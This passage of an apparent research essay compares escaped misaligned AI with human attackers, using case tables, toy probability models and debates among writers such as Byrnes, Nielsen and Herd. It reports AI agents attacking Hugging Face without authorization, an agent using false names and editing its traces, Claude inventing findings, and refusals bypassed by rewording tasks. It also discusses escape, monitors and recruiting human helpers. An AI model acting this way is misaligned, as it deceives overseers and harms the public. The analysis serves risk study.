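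A person would find several of the steps easier than an escaped AI would. People already have bank accounts and identity documents. They also don't need to steal a model, because anyone can download the models that completed the copying task in the experiment by Air and colleagues. Once someone has downloaded a model, no provider can ban them from using it. With $10,000, a lone attacker could rent 1,000 of the $2-an-hour machines for five hours, though most criminals wouldn't know how to use that much hardware. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023.

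States can get far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate is 660,000, more than Epoch thought OpenAI was using to run its models that year. Those chips weren't all in one place or controlled by one buyer, but the estimate suggests that chip restrictions won't keep a determined government from running agents on a huge scale.

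People can also mix models from different companies, which should reduce correlated failure. A misaligned AI could do this too, but another company's model might not share its aim and might report it. Karnofsky says it is unclear whether AIs would share many goals, but he thinks the chance is reasonably high if companies develop them in very similar ways. If they don't share many goals, a count of all the AI agents in the world would greatly overstate how many a single rogue AI could rely on.

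### The advantage that remains

A misaligned AI's clearest advantage in numbers is that it may already be running on so many of its developer's machines that an outsider would have to pay billions of dollars a year to rent as many. Those machines may also run the developer's best models before anyone else can use them. But this advantage comes from control of the machines, so a person who controlled the company, or a government that had taken it over, could direct just as many copies.

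The copies may also share the AI's aim, in which case it wouldn't have to trick them into helping, as GTG-1002's operators tricked Claude. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, GPT-5.4 refused the task in 56 percent of runs, and the larger Qwen model refused in 62 percent of its first set. But those refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could get around them by describing the task differently. The owner of a downloaded model can also train it not to refuse. So a shared aim is a real advantage over a human who depends on a well-guarded commercial model, but only a small one over a human with a downloaded model.

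Both advantages are greatest while the AI stays with its developer, but that is also where people can most easily switch it off. If it escapes, it has to earn or steal its computing power as a human criminal would, but without a legal identity and probably with a much larger model to run.

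## Which kind of rogue gains more when offense gets easier

An escaped AI would face many of the same problems as a human criminal, so the table compares, across five cases, what both kinds of attacker have managed in practice.

| Case | Competence | Patience | Secrecy | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1995 (people without AI) | Poor in biology, better in chemistry | Low: attacked before its weapons worked | Police missed several chances to stop it | About a dozen people in the inner circle |
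| Jia Tan, 2021–2024 (people with little or no AI) | High | High: 29 months | High, until an engineer noticed slow logins | Unknown, possibly one person |
| GTG-1002, 2025 (people using AI) | Good at routine intrusion, but Claude invented some findings | No sign of long waiting | Anthropic could see what its model was doing | A small team directing many Claude instances |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 (AI without authorization) | High at intrusion, but wrong about the scorer | Low: five days | Agents hardly tried to hide from people | About 700 agents |
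| UK live-internet test, 2026 (AI without authorization) | Wrote a real bug fix, but misjudged its target | Low: 34.5 hours | Agent used false names and edited its traces | Mostly one agent |

Three of these attackers acted on a false belief that they hadn't properly checked. Aum thought its biological agent might work, the Hugging Face agents thought a strict scorer would fail them, and the agent in the UK test thought a machine in its test network would install a stranger's software. GTG-1002's operators avoided this problem by checking Claude's claims, which slowed them down. As far as anyone knows, they were the only attackers of the five to get what they wanted, though they broke into only a handful of about 30 targets.

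The cases differ most in numbers and patience. Aum's leaders took years to unite about a dozen people, while hundreds of agents joined the Hugging Face attack within hours. Jia Tan was the only attacker in these cases who waited for years. This reverses the usual picture of hasty people and patient AI, but the agents' tasks ended within days, so they had no reason to wait.

The table can't settle which kind of attacker is more dangerous, so going further requires arguing from theory. Aum is the only one of the five that wanted mass death, so neither AI case shows what a system with that aim would do. The table also leaves out attackers who were never caught, and they may have been more patient and secretive than these five.

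### Three views of where the danger lies

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that well-behaved artificial general intelligence (AGI) would often fail to protect people from out-of-control AGI. By AGI he means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Attacking may be easier than defending, defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust a friendly AGI enough to let it act. He doubts that better cybersecurity or global coordination would solve this, which leaves drastic options such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on a friendly AGI that its makers can no longer correct.

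The 2025 post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds a legal reason, which is that a defending AI has an owner who must answer for what it does. A security company's AI has few legal options outside its clients' computers, a police AI has to wait for a crime in its own territory, and an army's AI could start a war by acting abroad. An attacking AI could take over any server it can break into, steal money and use it to hire people.

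The best reply is that defenders have advantages too, and the same post lists money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Human criminals can also break the law, so most of the attackers' advantages don't make an AI more dangerous than a person. But an AI attacker can create a problem of trust that a human group wouldn't. If it is a copy of the model that people use for defense, they have good reason to wonder whether the defending copies share its aims.

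Nielsen thinks the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would give to whoever directs it, and that people who argue about whether AI will escape control are missing this. He doubts that companies can keep this power safe by training models to refuse dangerous requests. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining a downloadable model to be much more helpful with pandemic agents.

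Nielsen uses fire to show that an easy action can cause enormous damage. Anyone can start a fire for free, and some fires kill many people. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on protection against fire and lost another $55 billion to it. So a society can survive a technology that makes harm very easy, but in this case the United States spent about five dollars on protection for every dollar it lost. Nielsen worries that science may uncover something far more destructive than fire.

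Byrnes objected that one AI might come to dominate all the others, in which case only its aims would matter and getting them right would be the whole problem. Nielsen answered that companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their models behave, so extra effort is better spent elsewhere, though he admitted that the issue is "genuinely very complicated". He is right that a pathogen does the same damage whoever releases it, but who the attacker is still affects how likely the release is and which defenses work. In his postscript, Nielsen writes that the first superintelligence will probably be extremely expensive and that cheap ones will probably follow. If so, an AI that escapes its developer could be the main danger early on, with human attackers becoming more important as the price falls.

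**Obedient AI in many hands.** Seth Herd worries about AGI that does what its owner says. His argument in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* has four steps:

1. The people in charge of AGI projects will build systems that follow orders, because these people like power and because such systems are probably easier to build than ones with good values of their own.
2. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first owners of AGI will find it hard to stop others from building it. Sabotage could fail or lead to nuclear war.
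3. AGI that can improve itself therefore spreads to more and more owners.
4. Eventually one of them orders an AGI to hide, improve itself and attack, and whoever attacks first probably wins.

Herd expects the worst people to attack first, since more ethical people would hesitate to risk mass destruction. The more owners these AI systems have, the more likely at least one is willing to attack, as in Bostrom's argument about the apocalyptic residual. Herd thinks a handful of governments with such systems could coexist for a while, as nine nuclear powers have, but not forever.

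One commenter replied that two of Herd's claims conflict. If the first attacker can win and suppress everyone else, a well-meaning owner could use the same abilities to stop AGI from spreading. If that is too hard, a malicious attacker couldn't hold on to power either. Herd answered that well-meaning owners would have these abilities but might put off using them until it was too late. He later changed his mind in part, and now expects the first owners to try to stop the spread even if it's risky. That makes the spread of AGI he feared less likely, but it gives the first owners a great deal of power.

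Herd and Byrnes disagree about which kind of rogue is more likely to exist. Herd considers Byrnes's scenario less likely than his own because he expects AI mostly to follow instructions. A simple calculation helps with the separate question of which kind benefits more when attacks become easier.

### An attack as a chain of steps

This model is an illustration with invented numbers. An attack has k steps, and failing at any of them ruins it. A human group has a 0.7 chance of completing each step, and an AI has a 0.95 chance. Twenty human groups try independently, and one AI tries once. The chance that at least one human group succeeds is

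1 − (1 − 0.7^k)^20

and the AI's chance is 0.95^k.

| Steps (k) | At least one of 20 human groups succeeds | The AI succeeds | Human groups needed to match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 4 |
| 5 | 97% | 77% | 9 |
| 8 | 70% | 66% | 19 |
| 10 | 44% | 60% | 32 |
| 20 | 1.6% | 36% | 557 |

If an attack takes ten steps, the AI is about 21 times as likely to succeed as any one human group, which is just enough to outweigh there being 20 groups. If it takes two steps, the AI is only 1.8 times as likely to succeed as any one group, and at least one of the 20 is almost certain to succeed. The AI is more likely to succeed than the groups combined only when the attack takes at least nine steps.

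A technology that cuts the attack from ten steps to two raises the humans' chance of success by 56 percentage points and the AI's by 30. Competence matters less when there are fewer chances to make a mistake, so the number of attackers matters more.

Technology could also make each step easier without removing any. If everyone's chance of failure is halved at each of ten steps, the human groups' chance of success rises to 99 percent and the AI's to 78 percent, so the humans again overtake the AI. The same happens if attackers can notice a failed step and retry it once, which raises the humans' chance to over 99.9 percent and the AI's to 98 percent. Noticing and retrying failed steps is easier when breaking into computers than when making a biological weapon.

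### Where the result breaks down

The humans' advantage depends on several assumptions, and reasonable changes to some of them reverse it.

| Change to the model | Steps | Human groups | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 human groups succeed or fail together | 2 | 49% | 90% |
| The AI also makes 20 independent attempts | 10 | 44% | Over 99.9% |
| The AI has only a 10% chance at one physical step | 10 | 44% | 6% |
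| A new tool removes that physical step | 9 | 56% | 63% |

The human groups may not be independent. If they all ask the same AI model for advice, it could make each group more competent but the groups less varied, so they may all make the same mistake. With two steps, the humans stay ahead only if the 20 groups are worth at least four independent attempts.

Human attackers would lose their advantage in numbers if copies of an AI could outnumber people, as Cold Takes argues, and make many independent attempts. With the competence assumed here, people have to make at least 2.5 times as many independent attempts as the AI to stay ahead, however few steps an attack takes. If the AI's copies tend to fail together, they would amount to fewer independent attempts than a simple count would give.

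The most important change is to give the AI one step it does badly. Suppose the attack includes physical laboratory work, which the AI has only a 10 percent chance of completing. Its overall chance of completing a ten-step attack falls from 60 to 6 percent. Now suppose someone invents an automated laboratory that removes this step for everyone. The humans' chance rises from 44 to 56 percent, but the AI's rises tenfold to 63 percent and is now higher than theirs.

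Easier offense favors human attackers, who are more numerous, when technology makes every step of an attack easier or removes steps that both kinds of attacker find about equally hard relative to the rest, but not when it removes the one step that was holding the AI back. Free hacking software probably helps human attackers more, since thousands of them lack the skill to write it, while robots and automated laboratories could help a misaligned AI more.

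The model is also conditional on the misaligned AI existing and attacking. If the probability of that is q, the AI's chance has to be multiplied by q. The AI is then ahead only if q is above about 73 percent with ten steps, or about 4 percent with 20 steps. Nobody has a reliable estimate of q, and the AI's choice between attacking and waiting makes it harder to estimate. The number of human groups, set at 20 here, is just as uncertain and would probably grow if the weapon became cheap.

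### From weak attackers to strong ones

Real human attackers range from lone amateurs to governments, so a single figure of 0.7 is crude. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modeled biological attacks across this range to find out whether many people with few resources or a few powerful actors pose the greater danger.

*Who Should We Fear More* also models an attack as a chain of independent steps. An actor's chance of success at each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve, so extra power helps most in the middle of the range. The number of actors follows a power law, so weak actors greatly outnumber strong ones. The most likely attacker is still a powerful one, but as the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become more likely attackers than powerful ones.

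A simple version shows why. (The particular formulas here are an illustration and not Sandberg and Nelson's own.) Let x be an actor's power, let the number of actors with that power be proportional to 1/x², and let the chance at each step be x/(1 + x). The number of successful attacks by actors of power x is then proportional to

(1/x²) × (x/(1 + x))^k

When an attack takes k steps, and k is more than two, actors with a 1 − 2/k chance of success at each step contribute the most successful attacks. The typical successful attacker gets each step right 90 percent of the time in a 20-step attack, 80 percent in a ten-step attack and 50 percent in a four-step attack. In a two-step attack, the weakest actors contribute the most.

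This supports the pattern in the model of 20 groups and one AI without depending on those two numbers. It also suggests that making an attack easier changes who is dangerous. A long chain of steps favors a government or a group like Aum but with better scientists, while a short one favors amateurs. But a powerful actor may not want to attack, and a government has much more to lose from a pandemic than a doomsday cult does.

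Sandberg and Nelson find that when the steps are not equally hard, the hardest one limits an actor most. Montague (2023) stresses that a single very hard step could overturn conclusions about who is most dangerous. The hardest step may be physical work for a misaligned AI, while for a human group it may be scientific skill or keeping the plot secret. An AI can therefore be strong at most steps but weak overall, which a single measure of power doesn't capture.

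*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives rough guesses about the sources of biological catastrophes that kill a substantial fraction of humanity. Excluding attacks by AI systems themselves, it attributes 65 to 95 percent of the risk to people outside governments, probably with a lot of help from AI in future, and 5 to 25 percent to state weapons programs. It adds that AI systems acting as attackers might end up outweighing every human source. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that AI-assisted humans could be most of the danger now and that misaligned AI could overtake them later, two views that people often treat as rivals.

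### When defenders improve too

Both models leave the defenders standing still. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws lets both sides improve. In it, a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D. If neither side finds them all, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

A × (1 − D/N)

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker is left with nine usable flaws on average. The attacker has 25 if each side finds 50, nine again if each finds 90, and none if each finds all 100. Better tools for finding flaws therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, as long as developers don't add new flaws faster than defenders find the old ones.

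Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever four conditions hold:

- A defender who fully covers one point of attack is safe there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- With less investment, the attacker can find points that the defender has covered poorly.
- The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds somewhere.

Missile attacks on a ship probably fail the second condition, because interceptors would get in one another's way before they could block every path. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its missile, and half of the missiles that get through hit the ship, then ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and 100 against 100 produce ten. In this case, the attacker keeps gaining as both sides spend more.

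Human attackers scattered around the world look more like the missiles. To cover every point, police would have to watch everyone who might build a weapon. They can't, which is a premise of Bostrom's hypothesis. If plots and police both double, the number of plots that get through may double too. Full coverage is more feasible for a misaligned AI inside its developer's data centers, since the company can record everything its agents do. So spending more on defense could work better against an AI that stays in those data centers than against a growing number of human attackers. This advantage depends on monitors that the AI can't corrupt, and it disappears if the AI escapes.

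Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders also do better when they find the same flaws as attackers, and suggest that highly developed automatic tools may overlap more in what they find than human experts do. A criminal with an old downloaded model may therefore be searching for flaws that defenders have already fixed with a newer model. An AI that its developer hasn't released yet could be ahead of the defenders' tools, which would make its attacks harder to anticipate.

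Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has only one round, so neither side can wait or learn from an earlier attack. They suspect that adding rounds wouldn't usually change the basic pattern, but they haven't studied this in depth. Learning between attacks matters a good deal in this comparison because the human groups make many attempts, and each failure could warn the defenders.

### Attacks that combine people and AI

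Dividing attackers into 20 human groups and one AI leaves out people using AI, who are already the most common attackers. With AI help, the 20 groups could together match the AI's chance of success without each becoming as competent as the AI. Each group's chance of completing a step would have to rise from 70 percent to only about 73 percent for a ten-step attack, or about 83 percent for a 20-step attack. If AI help raised it to 90 percent, at least one group would almost certainly succeed at a ten-step attack.

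This is the strongest reason to worry about AI-assisted people. They would combine the variety and numbers of human attackers with some of an AI's competence. But the calculation assumes that AI helps at every step, which it didn't in the 2025 laboratory trial.

A misaligned AI can make the opposite trade by hiring people for the steps it can't do. If it pays someone with a 70 percent chance of completing the one physical step, its chance of completing the ten-step attack rises from 6 to 44 percent. If there is also an even chance that the recruit goes to the police in time to stop the attack, the AI's chance falls to 22 percent. Recruiting people can therefore be worthwhile for an AI even if many of them would betray it, at least when only one step needs them.

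The owner of a misaligned AI will usually want to stop it once someone explains the danger. But *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an owner might want the AI to take over, perhaps believing it would run the world better, or might not believe it is a threat. Defenders would then need legal authority to act against the owner's wishes, and might have to wait until the AI broke the law. An obedient AI with a determined owner could therefore be harder to shut down than a disobedient one whose owner is alarmed.

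An AI that serves a human attacker may also have aims of its own. Herd's scenario is especially open to this because the owner tells the AI to hide and improve itself, which makes it harder for anyone, including the owner, to check its aims. Defenders who looked only for a human plot or only for a disobedient model might miss such a case.

### Whether exposing one copy stops the rest

A common objection to fearing a large population of AI copies is that catching one could defeat them all. If people discover that a model has a harmful aim, its developer can shut down every copy it controls, look for the same signs in other models and change how it trains the next one. By contrast, when police catch one terrorist group, unrelated groups can carry on.

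Repeated attempts could greatly raise the AI's chance of success. Suppose that many copies of the AI attempt the ten-step attack one after another, each with an independent 60 percent chance. If defenders learn nothing from failures, one copy will almost certainly succeed eventually. If each failure has a 50 percent chance of leading to a remedy that stops all later attempts, the overall chance is about 75 percent. If the first failure always leads to such a remedy, the chance is 60 percent, the same as for a single attempt. Assuming that the AI gets only one try therefore means assuming that people would respond perfectly to its first failure.

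Failed attacks can also help defenders against people, because a fix may block a method for everyone who would use it. Removing the XZ Utils backdoor protected computers against anyone who had learned how to use it. Suppose that in the two-step attack, each failure by a human group gives defenders a 10 percent chance of blocking the method before the next group tries. The human groups' overall chance of success then falls from over 99.9 percent to 91 percent. If defenders have a 20 percent chance of blocking the method, it falls to 83 percent, below the AI's 90 percent. The humans' advantage in numbers therefore depends on defenders being slow to learn, or on the groups using different methods.

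Exposure helps only if people act on it, and both the Japanese police and OpenAI's staff failed to act on early warnings. A developer also cannot shut down copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

A fix may also leave the cause in place. Training a model until it stops showing the behavior that exposed it may remove the harmful aim, or may only teach the model to hide that aim better. In the second case, the next failure would be harder to notice. Using a model's failures to make it safer requires finding out why it misbehaved, which takes longer than switching it off.

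The copies might all attack at once, in which case the first failure would come too late to help defenders stop the others. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face about a week after it ended.
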